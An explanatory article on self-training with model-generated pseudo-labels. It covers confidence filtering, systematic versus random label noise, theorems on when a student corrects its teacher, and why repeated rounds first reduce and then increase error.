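# Self-training on noisy self-generated labels, and whether learning easy examples first helps

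## How models train on their own labels, and what makes a label noisy or an example easy

Self-training is a machine learning method in which a model learns from labels assigned by a model rather than a person. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "ship" for a photograph, "spam" for an email, or 42 for an arithmetic problem. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, while unlabelled photographs and text are nearly free. So an engineer with a few hundred labelled examples and a million unlabelled ones trains a model on the few hundred, has it label the million, and trains again on the result. Researchers call the machine-made labels pseudo-labels. The model that assigns them is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student, though the two may be the same network at different times.

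Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and the student trains on them as if they were correct. Accuracy still often rises, but sometimes it falls while the model's confidence keeps increasing. A popular safeguard is to start with easy examples, those the model fits early or labels with high confidence. Whether this helps depends heavily on what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

### The loop

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, give the procedure as a short algorithm, which comes to this:

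1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Run it on the unlabelled examples, which gives each one a score for every class.
3. Select the examples whose scores pass some rule, such as a top probability above 0.95, and take the predicted class as the pseudo-label.
4. Move those examples into the training set and train a new classifier on everything in it.
5. Repeat until the unlabelled pool is empty or nothing more passes the rule.

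Step 4 trains the new classifier to minimise the average loss on the true labels plus the average loss on the pseudo-labels multiplied by a constant, which sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the target.

The traditional reason for step 3, selecting only the confident labels, is that a model that labels the whole pool at once and retrains on it will perform just as it did before, because the retrained model has only learned to copy the original. Amini and colleagues repeat this reason in their survey, but it is incomplete, since some methods label everything at once and still improve. Selection still became standard. It assumes that classifiers make most of their mistakes near the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, and that examples far from the boundary get high confidence, so the confident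 labels should be correct. Amini and colleagues also note that a very high threshold relies heavily on a confidence measure that came from a small labelled sample and may be biased.

### From pattern detectors to language models

Self-training dates back to at least 1965, when Scudder analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. The machine converges to the best possible detector if a teacher supplies the right answers. Scudder found that a machine trained on its own output instead did not reach this optimum, but performed almost as well in practical cases.

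Thirty years later, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* applied the loop to words with two meanings. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether each of 7,538 uses of the word "plant" meant a living thing or a factory. Without labelling any by hand, Yarowsky assigned the 82 uses near the word "life" to the living-thing class and the 106 near "manufacturing" to the factory class, which left 98% of the data unlabelled. A classifier trained on those 188 examples found further clues, such as "animal" or "equipment" nearby, and used them to label more sentences. Each round added the sentences that scored above a threshold to the training set. Over twelve such words, the best version of the method averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand labels.

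In Yarowsky's experiment, an example could leave the training set again. If new evidence lowered its probability below the threshold, it went back to the unlabelled pool, and a later round could label it differently. Yarowsky reports that this usually repaired early mistakes, because most sentences contain several clues to the same meaning. However, some strong clues could "become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class", so he also widened the window of surrounding words and randomly changed the threshold to correct them.

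Poor starting seeds can make self-training less accurate than always guessing the more common meaning. For "sake" (benefit, or the drink), seeding the loop with two words gave 59.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common meaning would have given 82.8%. With seeds from a dictionary definition, the same loop reached 95.8%.

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought the method to deep neural networks. Lee's network takes its own most probable class for each unlabelled image as the target, with no confidence threshold, and recomputes that target at every weight update. Training starts on true labels only, and the weight on the pseudo-labelled part of the loss then rises linearly from 0 to 3. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels reduced the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labelled images, and from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100. The 100-image result varied considerably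 depending on which images Lee drew.

Language models now train on their own answers in much the same way. The model writes several solutions to a problem that has no answer key, a rule such as agreement with the majority selects which to keep or reward, and training makes those answers more likely. The label here is a piece of text. When an outside check such as a software test selects the answers, the labels no longer come purely from the model, so its own errors are less of a concern.

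### Hard labels, soft labels and confidence

A classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one per class. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, define a pseudo-label as such a list. In a problem with three classes, a soft pseudo-label might be (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). The corresponding hard pseudo-label is (0, 1, 0), which assigns all the probability to the most likely class and so loses the information about how uncertain the classifier was.

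Lee showed that training on hard pseudo-labels amounts to minimising the entropy of the model's predictions, which pushes each output towards 0 or 1. In the MNIST experiment with 600 labels, entropy on the unlabelled images dropped from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Accuracy also rose, so most of the added confidence was justified. But the method doesn't check whether a label is correct, and a wrong hard label increases the model's confidence just as readily. This is how confirmation bias starts, in which a model grows more confident in its own errors.

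Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its top class. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the predictions it makes at 0.9 are correct. In self-training, a rule that keeps every label above 0.95 confidence depends on calibration. A rule that keeps the most confident half depends only on ranking, meaning that right answers score above wrong ones, which can be true even if the model is overconfident. Calibration is also an average, so a model can be calibrated over a whole dataset but badly miscalibrated on one kind of item within it.

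### Random, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

"Label noise" means wrong labels in training data. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. It is hard to predict the damage from this share alone, because the errors can follow quite different patterns.

Random noise does not depend on the content of the example. In the symmetric version, with K classes and an error rate δ, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − δ and gets each wrong label with probability δ/(K − 1). With ten classes and an error rate of 20%, each wrong label has a probability of about 2.2%.

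Under class-dependent noise, the probability of each assigned label depends only on the example's true class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, regardless of the photograph's background or angle. A table of these probabilities, with one row per true class and one column per assigned class, describes the noise completely.

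Label noise is instance-dependent when the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a photograph of a dog with the contrast turned down step by step. The fur and snout fade but the silhouette remains, so "black cat" becomes the plausible label. Other dog photographs in the same dataset are not at risk of this error.

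The errors in self-training are of this last kind almost by construction, because the model computes each label from the input. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) describes the label for example $x_i$ as a draw from a probability distribution $h(x_i)$, where $h$ is the network itself if the labeller is a trained network. If the network always outputs its top class, the label is not random. A model like this with 80% accuracy mislabels the same fifth of the items every time until further training changes it, whereas a clerk who makes random slips 20% of the time has a 20% chance of error on every item.

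In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, label items in ten datasets of linked documents, products and web pages. The model labeled the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* as "Middle East", while the dataset has it under "World". When they generated ten sets of noisy labels for one citation network, uniform random errors were spread evenly over the items, while the language model's errors repeatedly fell on the same items.

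They then trained a graph neural network (a network that classifies items partly by their links) on each kind of noise at the same error rate. The language model's labels gave lower accuracy than uniform noise on nine of the ten datasets. On the History dataset, a collection of books, accuracy was 83.2% with clean labels, 82.4% with uniform noise on 32% of the labels, and 66.5% with the same number of errors from the language model. The effect of label noise therefore depends heavily on the pattern of errors as well as the error rate. Some of the language model's errors are debatable, such as filing a book on Islam under "Middle East", and the teacher and student were different models, so this isn't self-training in the strict sense.

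Noise that depends on the example is not always so harmful. Kim and colleagues also generated noise from a graph network's predicted probabilities, so that items with less certain predictions were more likely to get a wrong label. This did far less damage on History (81.5%) than the language model's noise. They argue that items near the decision boundary are ambiguous anyway, so wrong labels there change the model little, whereas the language model tended to mislabel items as a few particular classes.

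*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) considers a point where the true class has probability $m_k$, its nearest rival has probability $m_j$, and a fraction $p$ of the true labels flips to the rival. The true class then has probability $(1-p)m_k$ and the rival has $m_j + p\,m_k$, so the rival becomes the more likely label once $p$ exceeds $(m_k - m_j)/2m_k$. At a clear point, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this takes a flip rate above 44%. At an ambiguous point, with 0.55 and 0.45, about 9% is enough, but little accuracy is lost because the two classes were almost equally likely. Random noise at 20% therefore doesn't change the most likely label at clear points. But a model that is reliably wrong about a clear case has a flip rate of 100% on it. Such errors are systematic, recurring across examples because the examples share some feature, and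 they are the main concern.

### What counts as easy

There are at least four common measures of how easy an example is, and papers tend to write "easy" for all of them.

Loss is the most common measure of how easy an example is. If the model gives probability 0.9 to the label in the training set, the usual loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11; at probability 0.1 it is 2.3. Small-loss selection keeps the low-loss examples on the assumption that their labels are correct. Kim and colleagues tested this on the language model's labels and found that correct ones reached low loss sooner on the History dataset. But loss detected wrong labels only moderately well. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the graph network averaged 59.8 over the ten datasets using loss averaged over all of training, and 74.5 using loss at the best single moment, which can only be identified with the true labels.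 Islam and colleagues report that Co-Teaching, a well-known method based on small loss, can fail on labels that models assigned to degraded images, in ways that did not appear at similar error rates when the noise came from unreliable labellers.

Self-training relies on confidence because measuring it requires no label. When a model has just given an example its top class as a hard label, its loss on that label is −log of its confidence, so the two measures rank examples identically and filtering on loss as well adds nothing. Loss provides new information only if the student differs from the teacher or has trained on other data since labeling the examples.

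The third measure is the epoch, or pass through the training data, at which the model learns the example. An example counts as learned once the model predicts its given label. Stricter versions also require the model to keep predicting that label afterwards. Unlike loss at one moment, this measure reflects the model's predictions over the course of training. It still measures agreement with the given label, whether or not that label is correct, and the model learns some mislabelled examples early.

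Agreement among samples is the measure that suits language models. If a model answers the same question 16 times and 12 answers match, agreement is 75%. One can also poll several different models, as Islam and colleagues do when they average the predictions of a pool of classifiers into one soft label. Kage and colleagues note that researchers who use several models hope each will fail independently. But 16 samples from one model share the same training, so if that training left a misconception, all 16 may repeat it.

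### Ordering, selecting and weighting

Researchers use a ranking of examples in three ways, and often call all three "curriculum".

Ordering changes when each example enters training, but every example is eventually used. Amini and colleagues describe a pseudo-labelling scheme that starts with the most confident predictions and loosens the cut-off in steps of 20 percentage points until the whole pool is included. Selecting permanently excludes some examples, as a fixed threshold does with any that never reach it. Weighting keeps every example but makes some count more in the loss. Lee's rising coefficient is a coarse weight because, at any given moment, it is the same for every unlabelled image.

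When labels are fixed in advance, changing the order of the examples never removes a wrong label and only delays when the model sees it. Order can do more in self-training, because the model learns from the first batch before it labels the second. A good first batch improves those later labels, but the model repeats any consistent error it learned from a bad one. A result about one of these techniques therefore doesn't transfer to another, and "easy examples first" may describe any of the three.

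### A thousand labels

Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs, 800 of them correctly, and an engineer keeps the 500 most confident labels for the next round of training. Between 0 and 200 of those 500 labels could be wrong, depending on how well the model's confidence ranks correct labels above incorrect ones.

If confidence tracks correctness, the confident half might be 95% right, with 25 errors, and the other 175 errors would be in the half left out. The method works in this case, which is the one people have in mind when they recommend it.

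Now suppose that 100 of the photographs show planes over the sea, and that the model confidently labels them all as ships because of the blue background. The other 100 errors are scattered among photographs that are difficult for it. All 100 photographs of planes end up in the confident half. Even if the other 400 labels in that half are right, it is only 80% right, the same as the whole batch.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
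|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tracks correctness: confident half | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Confidence tracks correctness: other half | 325 | 175 | 65% |
| 100 planes confidently called ships: confident half | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 planes confidently called ships: other half | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Calling the selected half "exactly as good" as the full batch overstates its quality. Planes labelled as ships made up 10% of the full batch but make up 20% of the selected half. The filter removed all the scattered errors, which would have done the least harm, and doubled the concentration of the one error that a student model can easily learn.

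Checking the model's calibration would not reveal this problem. If the model reported a confidence of 0.8 on each of those 500 photographs, it would be perfectly calibrated over the group and wrong about every plane in it. Ordering the photographs by confidence instead of selecting among them would put the planes in the first round, and weighting them by confidence would give the planes the most weight. The engineer could find the problem by checking some of the confident labels against the truth, but the appeal of self-training is that it doesn't require this. Without that check, how well self-training works depends on whether the easy examples are correctly labelled.

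## A proof that a student can correct its teacher's errors

A student can do better than its teacher even though self-training adds no new information about the correct labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove this for training that also pushes the student to give similar inputs the same label. If a wrongly labelled example is surrounded by correctly labelled examples of the same class, the student can keep the wrong label only by treating near-identical inputs differently or getting the neighbours wrong too, and training penalises both.

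### Neighbours, expansion and separation

The proof starts from small changes to an input that should leave its label alone, such as cropping a photograph or shifting its colours slightly. For an input $x$, let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ be the set of all such altered versions, plus everything within a small distance $r$ of one. Two inputs are neighbours if these sets overlap, meaning that some third input is a slight alteration of both:

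$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{x' : \mathcal{B}(x) \cap \mathcal{B}(x') \neq \emptyset\}$$

The neighbourhood of a group $V$, written $\mathcal{N}(V)$, contains the neighbours of all its members, and the members themselves.

Expansion means that any small group within a class has a neighbourhood several times its own size. Write $P_i(V)$ for the share of class $i$ that falls in $V$. The class satisfies $(a, c)$-expansion if every group with $P_i(V) \leq a$ also satisfies

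$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \geq \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $c = 5$, for example, any 2% of the plane photographs must have a neighbourhood covering at least 10% of the plane photographs. A small group of plane photographs with no neighbours outside the group would break this condition, because its expansion factor is 1.

Separation means that examples of different classes are rarely neighbours. Let $R_{\mathcal{B}}(G)$ be the share of examples for which a classifier $G$ labels some altered version differently from the original. Separation requires $R_{\mathcal{B}}(G^*) \le \mu$, where $G^*$ is the true labelling and $\mu$ is a small number.

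Both conditions concern every input that could occur, because training examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues show that classes shaped like high-dimensional bell curves satisfy the expansion condition. With a small radius, any group of up to half the class expands by a factor of 1.5. Tripling the radius gives a factor of 6 for groups of up to 16% of the class.

### The objective and the bound

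Call the teacher $G_{\text{pl}}$ and its share of wrong labels $\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})$. Let $D(G)$ be the share of examples on which the student $G$ disagrees with the teacher. The student minimises

$$\frac{(c+1)\,D(G) + 2c\,R_{\mathcal{B}}(G)}{c-1} - \text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})$$

In the numerator, the first term penalizes disagreement with the pseudo-labels and the second penalizes inconsistency. The last term, the teacher's error, doesn't depend on the student, so it doesn't affect training. Inconsistency always has a larger weight than disagreement, 1.5 times as large at $c = 3$ and approaching twice as large as $c$ grows.

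The theorem has three conditions:

1. The teacher mislabels less than a third of every class. Call its share of errors in the worst class $\bar{a}$.
2. Every class expands by a factor $\bar{c} > 3$ on groups of up to $\bar{a}$.
3. The classes are separated, with at most $\mu$ of the examples inconsistent under the true labels.

Set $c = \min\{1/\bar{a},\, \bar{c}\}$. The cap is there because a group that makes up 20% of a class can't grow more than fivefold before it fills the class. Any student $\hat{G}$ that minimises the objective then satisfies

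$$\text{Err}(\hat{G}) \leq \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

Here is what the bound gives for a teacher that is equally accurate in every class:

| Teacher's error | Expansion $\bar{c}$ | $c$ after the cap | Student's error at most, $\mu = 0$ | Student's error at most, $\mu = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 6 | 5 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
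| 20% | 4 | 4 | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| 30% | 6 | 3.3 | 25.7% | 28.6% |

The guaranteed relative reduction in error is largest when the teacher is accurate. The teacher's error on its worst class limits the guarantee for all classes. If a teacher has 10% error overall but 30% in one class, the proof guarantees only that the student's error is at most 8.6%, even if the classes are perfectly separated.

The bound follows from a lemma that, given the first two conditions, any classifier's true error is at most its value on the objective. The true labelling disagrees with the teacher on a fraction $\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})$ of the examples and is inconsistent on at most a fraction $\mu$. Substituting these into the objective gives the right-hand side of the bound. The student minimises the objective, so the student's value on it is no higher than the true labelling's.

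### How the neighbours overrule a wrong label

The proof of the lemma is a counting argument, which is easiest to follow in a simplified case with numbers. Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of the examples in one class, and $c = 5$. Suppose also that the student is perfectly consistent and disagrees with the teacher on 20% of the examples, as the true labelling would.

Could this student keep wrong labels on 8% of the class?

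- By expansion, those 8% have a neighbourhood of at least 40% of the class.
- At most 20% of the class is mislabelled, so at least 20% consists of neighbours that the teacher labelled correctly.
- The student is consistent, so it gives these neighbours the same wrong labels. It therefore disagrees with the teacher on at least 20% of the class.
- It also disagrees with the teacher on the other 12% of the class, where it corrected a wrong label.

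That makes at least 32% disagreement, but the student was allowed only 20%, so it can't have kept the wrong labels on 8% of the examples. The minimum disagreement falls to 20% when it keeps 5%, since those examples have at least 5% of correctly labelled neighbours and the other 15% are corrected. In general, the student keeps wrong labels on at most $\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})/(c-1)$ of the examples. By a similar count, it makes new errors on at most the same share of examples, among those the teacher had right. Adding the two shares gives the 2 in the bound.

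The argument doesn't require the teacher's errors to be random. It still works if they fall on the worst possible 20% of examples, as long as every part of that 20% has enough neighbours outside it.

### Two clusters

Suppose a class consists of 20 photographs of planes, 16 over land and 4 over the sea. All the photographs within each group are neighbours, but no photograph over land neighbours one over the sea. The teacher labels two of the land photographs and all four of the sea photographs as ships. With P for "plane" and S for "ship":

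```
              Teacher             Student

Over land     P P P P S P P P     P P P P P P P P
              P P S P P P P P     P P P P P P P P

Over sea      S S S S             S S S S
```

A consistent student must give all 16 land photographs the same label. The teacher labeled 14 of them "plane" and two "ship", so the student contradicts it least by choosing "plane" for all of them, which corrects both errors. The student could instead keep the errors and be somewhat inconsistent, but the objective penalizes that more than contradicting the teacher twice.

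Labelling the four sea photographs all "ship" or all "plane" would be perfectly consistent, but "ship" agrees with the teacher on all four and "plane" on none. The student that minimises the objective therefore keeps all four errors.

The teacher's 30% error rate was within the limit, but expansion failed because the sea photographs and their neighbourhood each make up 20% of the class. The overall error still fell from 30% to 20%, so an engineer watching only the accuracy would think the method had worked, even though all the remaining errors are systematic.

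If the teacher is confident about the sea photographs, a confidence filter doesn't help either. It removes only the two scattered errors, which the neighbours would have corrected anyway.

A few correctly labelled photographs of planes over a coastline would help, if they were close enough to both groups to be neighbours of each. The student would then need to give everything the same label, and that label would be "plane". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), which studies strong models that learn from weaker ones, similarly attributes expansion to overlap points, examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one.

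Separation can fail in the same example. If the sea photographs of planes are neighbours of photographs of real ships, some neighbours have different true labels. This raises $\mu$, and the consistency term pulls the planes further towards "ship".

### A teacher above the limit, and a student without the consistency term

If the teacher mislabels 9 of the 16 land photographs as "ship", the consistent answer that disagrees with the fewest teacher labels is "ship" for all 16, and self-training turns 9 errors into 16. With 7 errors out of 16, or 44%, the correct labels would still be the majority, and self-training would fix all 7. The guarantee runs out at one third, because $\bar{a} = 1/3$ caps $c$ at 3 and the factor $2/(c-1)$ reaches 1, but accuracy doesn't suddenly collapse there.

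The limit applies to each class separately, so a teacher can be 95% accurate overall and still exceed it by mislabelling 40% of a class that makes up a tenth of the data.

Without the consistency term, the proof has nothing to work with. A sufficiently flexible student can match every pseudo-label, including the wrong ones, and reach zero loss. Wei and colleagues tested how much the term matters in practice by training a teacher on one image dataset and self-training on another. For consistency they used virtual adversarial training, which penalises a network when a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input alters its prediction. These are the accuracies on three of their six tasks:

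| Labelled data → unlabelled data | Teacher | Pseudo-labels only | With consistency | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → digits on coloured backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 93.8% |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| STL-10 photographs → CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.0% |

The full method also trains the network to stay consistent on unseen images, and lets it ignore a fraction of the pseudo-labels. Consistency made a very large difference on the first task and almost none on the third. Each figure is the best accuracy reached during a single training run, so small differences mean little.

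Students trained on pseudo-labels alone beat the teacher on all six tasks, which the theorem does not explain. Ordinary network training alone evidently keeps the student from copying some of the teacher's errors. The student also improved on the three tasks where the teacher was wrong more than a third of the time. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a gain but clearly not necessary.

A network can make consistent predictions that are wrong, so training for consistency without pseudo-labels can fail. On the coloured digits, a version that dropped the pseudo-labels and trained the network to make confident, consistent predictions reached only 28.9% accuracy, about half the teacher's.

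### Does real data expand?

Expansion is hard to check because it concerns images that nobody has collected. Wei and colleagues got around this by using BigGAN, a network that generates photographs, and searching everything it could produce. They trained a classifier on ten broad categories such as dog, truck and fungus, and it reached 93.74% accuracy. They then took 200 generated images per category and, for each one, looked for a very similar image that the classifier got wrong. They found one within a fixed small distance for 20% of the images.

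The classifier's mistakes made up 6.26% of all images, so their neighbourhood was about 3.2 times as large, just above the required 3. After self-training with consistency, accuracy rose to 95.69%, and the new classifier corrected 67% of the misclassified neighbours that the search had found (excluding those almost identical to their starting image). It corrected them more often when they were closer to the starting image. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it only measures expansion for the mistakes as a whole. The theorem requires expansion for every small group, and a group like the planes over the sea could easily expand too little even though the overall ratio is 3.2.

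Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version that is easier to test. It requires expansion only between correctly and wrongly labelled examples, and only for groups that the student's mistakes could produce. The student also needs to give an example the same label as most of its neighbours, rather than all of them. Their $c$ is on a different scale from that of Wei and colleagues, so the two can't be compared.

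The test used film reviews and a crude teacher, which labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. Each review's neighbours were paraphrases generated by language models. For negative reviews, the measured expansion was 0.85 and the teacher's error was 11%. The theory predicted a student error of at most 5%, and the actual error was 4%. For positive reviews, expansion was only 0.50 and the teacher's error was 33%. The bound was 37%, so it didn't guarantee any improvement, and the student's error was 35%, slightly worse than the teacher's. The measured expansion therefore correctly indicated which class the student would improve on. This is only one dataset with two classes, but few other tests compare a bound based on measured expansion with the student's actual error.

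Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, repeated the measurement on cell nuclei in images of rat brains. They found an expansion of 0.43. The teacher's error was 19%, the student's was 16%, and the bound on the student's error was 32%. They describe the bound as reasonably close to the observed error, but because it is above the teacher's 19%, it does not rule out a student much worse than its teacher.

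Most of the other recent work assumes expansion and builds on it. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theorem to cases where some kinds of error count more than others. *COSMOS* (2026) relies on an expansion condition for federated learning, in which many devices train together without pooling their data. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses expansion to argue that a few confident examples of a rare class can spread their label to nearby examples. That is plausible if expansion holds, but a teacher's error rate is also most likely to exceed one third on rare classes.

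*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) applies the bound of Lang and colleagues and notes that a stricter filter for easy examples leaves a smaller labelled set, which may no longer resemble the examples removed. The guarantee for the removed examples depends on that resemblance, so a filter can reduce the number of wrong labels and still weaken the case for trusting the student on those examples.

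### When the wrong labels are coin flips

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) also proves that a model can improve on its labels, but without using a consistency term. Every example in the dataset starts with a label, which is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$, independently of the example and of all the other labels. The two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary with a gap between them, and the data follow a bell curve in the directions along the boundary.

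Their first classifier is an average of the $n$ training points, each multiplied by its noisy label:

$$\hat{\theta}_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{y}_i x_i$$

The classifier assigns a new point to a class by the sign of the point's inner product with $\hat{\theta}_0$. The second step replaces every training point's given label with this classifier's prediction, then recomputes the average using the new labels.

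Random flips shrink the average but don't bias its direction. A fraction $1 - p$ of the labels are correct and add to the signal, while a fraction $p$ are wrong and subtract from it, which leaves $1 - 2p$ of the signal. At $p = 0.45$ only a tenth is left, but with enough examples the noise averages out and the classifier gets most of the labels right. The second average then uses these much cleaner labels.

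The proof compares a lower limit on the first classifier's error with an upper limit on the second's. Both shrink exponentially as $n$ grows. The rate depends on $(1-2p)^2$ in the first case and, for the main term, on roughly $1-2p$ in the second. At $p = 0.45$ those are 0.01 and 0.1, so retraining has a large advantage when the labels are very noisy. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions and let $m = d/(1-2p)^2$. Das and colleagues prove that retraining raises accuracy if $p$ is close enough to $1/2$ and

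$$m \log m \;\lesssim\; n \;\lesssim\; d\,m$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors, and this version also leaves out the size of the gap and the spread of the data. For 100 dimensions and $p = 0.45$, the range is about 92,000 to a million examples, but the result is asymptotic, so these figures only indicate the scale. With too few examples, the first classifier's labels are no better than the ones it was given. Das and colleagues think the upper limit may be an artefact of their proof.

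The two theorems make almost opposite assumptions about errors. Wei and colleagues allow any pattern of errors, including errors that depend on the example's content, as long as at most a third of each class is wrong and every small group of examples has enough neighbours. Das and colleagues allow nearly half the labels to be wrong, but the errors must be random and independent of one another and of the example's content. Their theorem doesn't cover a labeller that calls every plane over the sea a ship, because those errors all push the average the same way instead of cancelling. It also covers only one round of retraining. After that, the labels come from the model, whose errors are not random because they concentrate near the decision boundary.

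Das and colleagues also tested retraining on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, after adding random noise to the labels as a privacy measure. At the highest noise level only 32.6% of the given labels were correct. The first network reached 57.8% accuracy on test images, and retraining on its predictions raised this to 60.1%.

Retraining only on images where the network's prediction matched the given label did better still, at 63.8%. This kept about 31% of the images, and 76% of their labels were correct, compared with 59% of the network's predictions overall. The check works because the noise in the given labels came from a random process rather than from the network, so a match is evidence that the label is right. Ordinary self-training can't use this check because the only label on an unlabelled image is the one the model assigned.

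## Why the first rounds of self-training help and later rounds hurt

The expansion theorem and the result on coin-flip labels each cover a single round, but people often repeat the loop. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) calculate the effect of many rounds on linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Test error can fall for a few rounds and then rise, because each round removes noise quickly and signal slowly.

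### An illustration with one number

Suppose the correct value of a weight is 10, and the first fit gives 10 plus a random error with a typical size of 4. Suppose also that each round of self-training keeps 90% of the signal and 50% of the noise. These percentages are purely illustrative. After $t$ rounds, the expected squared error is

$$(10 - 10 \times 0.9^t)^2 + (4 \times 0.5^t)^2$$

| Round | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
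|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 0.1 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 16.8 |

The error is lowest after two rounds. By then almost no noise is left to remove, so further rounds only lose signal, and after five rounds the error is higher than at the start.

No procedure could do this to a single number, because there is no way to identify which part of it is noise. It becomes possible with many features, when the signal and the noise point in different directions.

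### The regression model

Wu and colleagues start with $n$ examples, each with $p$ features and a label $y = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ is the vector of true weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more features than examples, so many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, including their noise. The procedure picks the shortest of these vectors.

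Every later round draws $n$ new inputs, labels them with the current model, and fits a new model to only those labels. The conference version of the paper, *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, calls this self-distillation and treats it as a special case of self-training.

The new inputs span only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions. The student learns its teacher's weights within that span and sets everything outside it to zero, so

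$$\hat\beta_t = P_t\,\hat\beta_{t-1}$$

where $P_t$ is the projection onto the span of the new inputs. If $n$ were at least $p$, the student would copy its teacher exactly and nothing would ever change.

Each projection keeps only $n/p$ of the squared length of noise that points in no particular direction. It keeps more of the signal if the signal lies in a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because nearly every batch captures that direction. In the simplest version of the model, the inputs have variance $s$ in one direction and variance 1 in all the others, and the true weights point along the first direction with length $r$. Each round then keeps a fraction $q = s/(s+\tau)$ of the signal's length, where $\tau = p/n - 1$. With $s = 25$ and twice as many features as examples, a round removes half of the noise's squared length and under 4% of the signal's length.

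### The U-shaped curve

Measured against the noiseless answer, the test error after $t$ rounds is $B_t + V_t$. The first part is the lost signal:

$$B_t = s\,\big(r - r\,q^{\,t+1}\big)^2$$

The exponent is $t+1$ because the first fit also misses some dimensions. As $t$ grows, $B_t$ rises towards $r^2 s$, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. The second part is the noise:

$$V_t = \frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau} + \frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,q^{\,2t+2}, \qquad V_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau} + \frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,q^2$$

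The first term of $V_t$ is the old noise, which shrinks by a constant factor. The second term is a small amount of new noise, which arises when a projection tilts the signal slightly and part of the signal becomes spurious weight on other features.

With $r = \sigma = 1$ and twice as many features as examples, the formulas give these total errors:

| Strength of the signal direction | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
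|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 5$ | 1.28 | **1.13** | 1.29 | 1.59 | 1.94 |
| $s = 25$ | 1.07 | 0.69 | **0.62** | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| $s = 100$ | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 | **0.29** | 0.32 |

When $s$ is large, there is a simple rule for when to stop. In that case $B_t \approx r^2\tau^2(t+1)^2/s$ and $V_t \approx \sigma^2/\big(\tau(1+\tau)^t\big)$. Going from round $t-1$ to round $t$ therefore removes about $\sigma^2/(1+\tau)^t$ of noise and adds about $r^2\tau^2(2t+1)/s$ of signal error. The round is worth running as long as

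$$(2t+1)(1+\tau)^t < \frac{s\,\sigma^2}{r^2\tau^2}$$

In the table's setting, the left side is 6, 20, 56 and 144 for rounds 1 to 4, and the right side is $s$. The rule stops after round 2 for $s = 25$ and after round 3 for $s = 100$, which agrees with the exact formulas. For $s = 5$ the approximation is too crude, and the rule would skip the only useful round. Each additional round requires roughly three times the variance along the signal direction, so only a few rounds are worthwhile even with very favourable data, though more are worthwhile when the labels are noisier.

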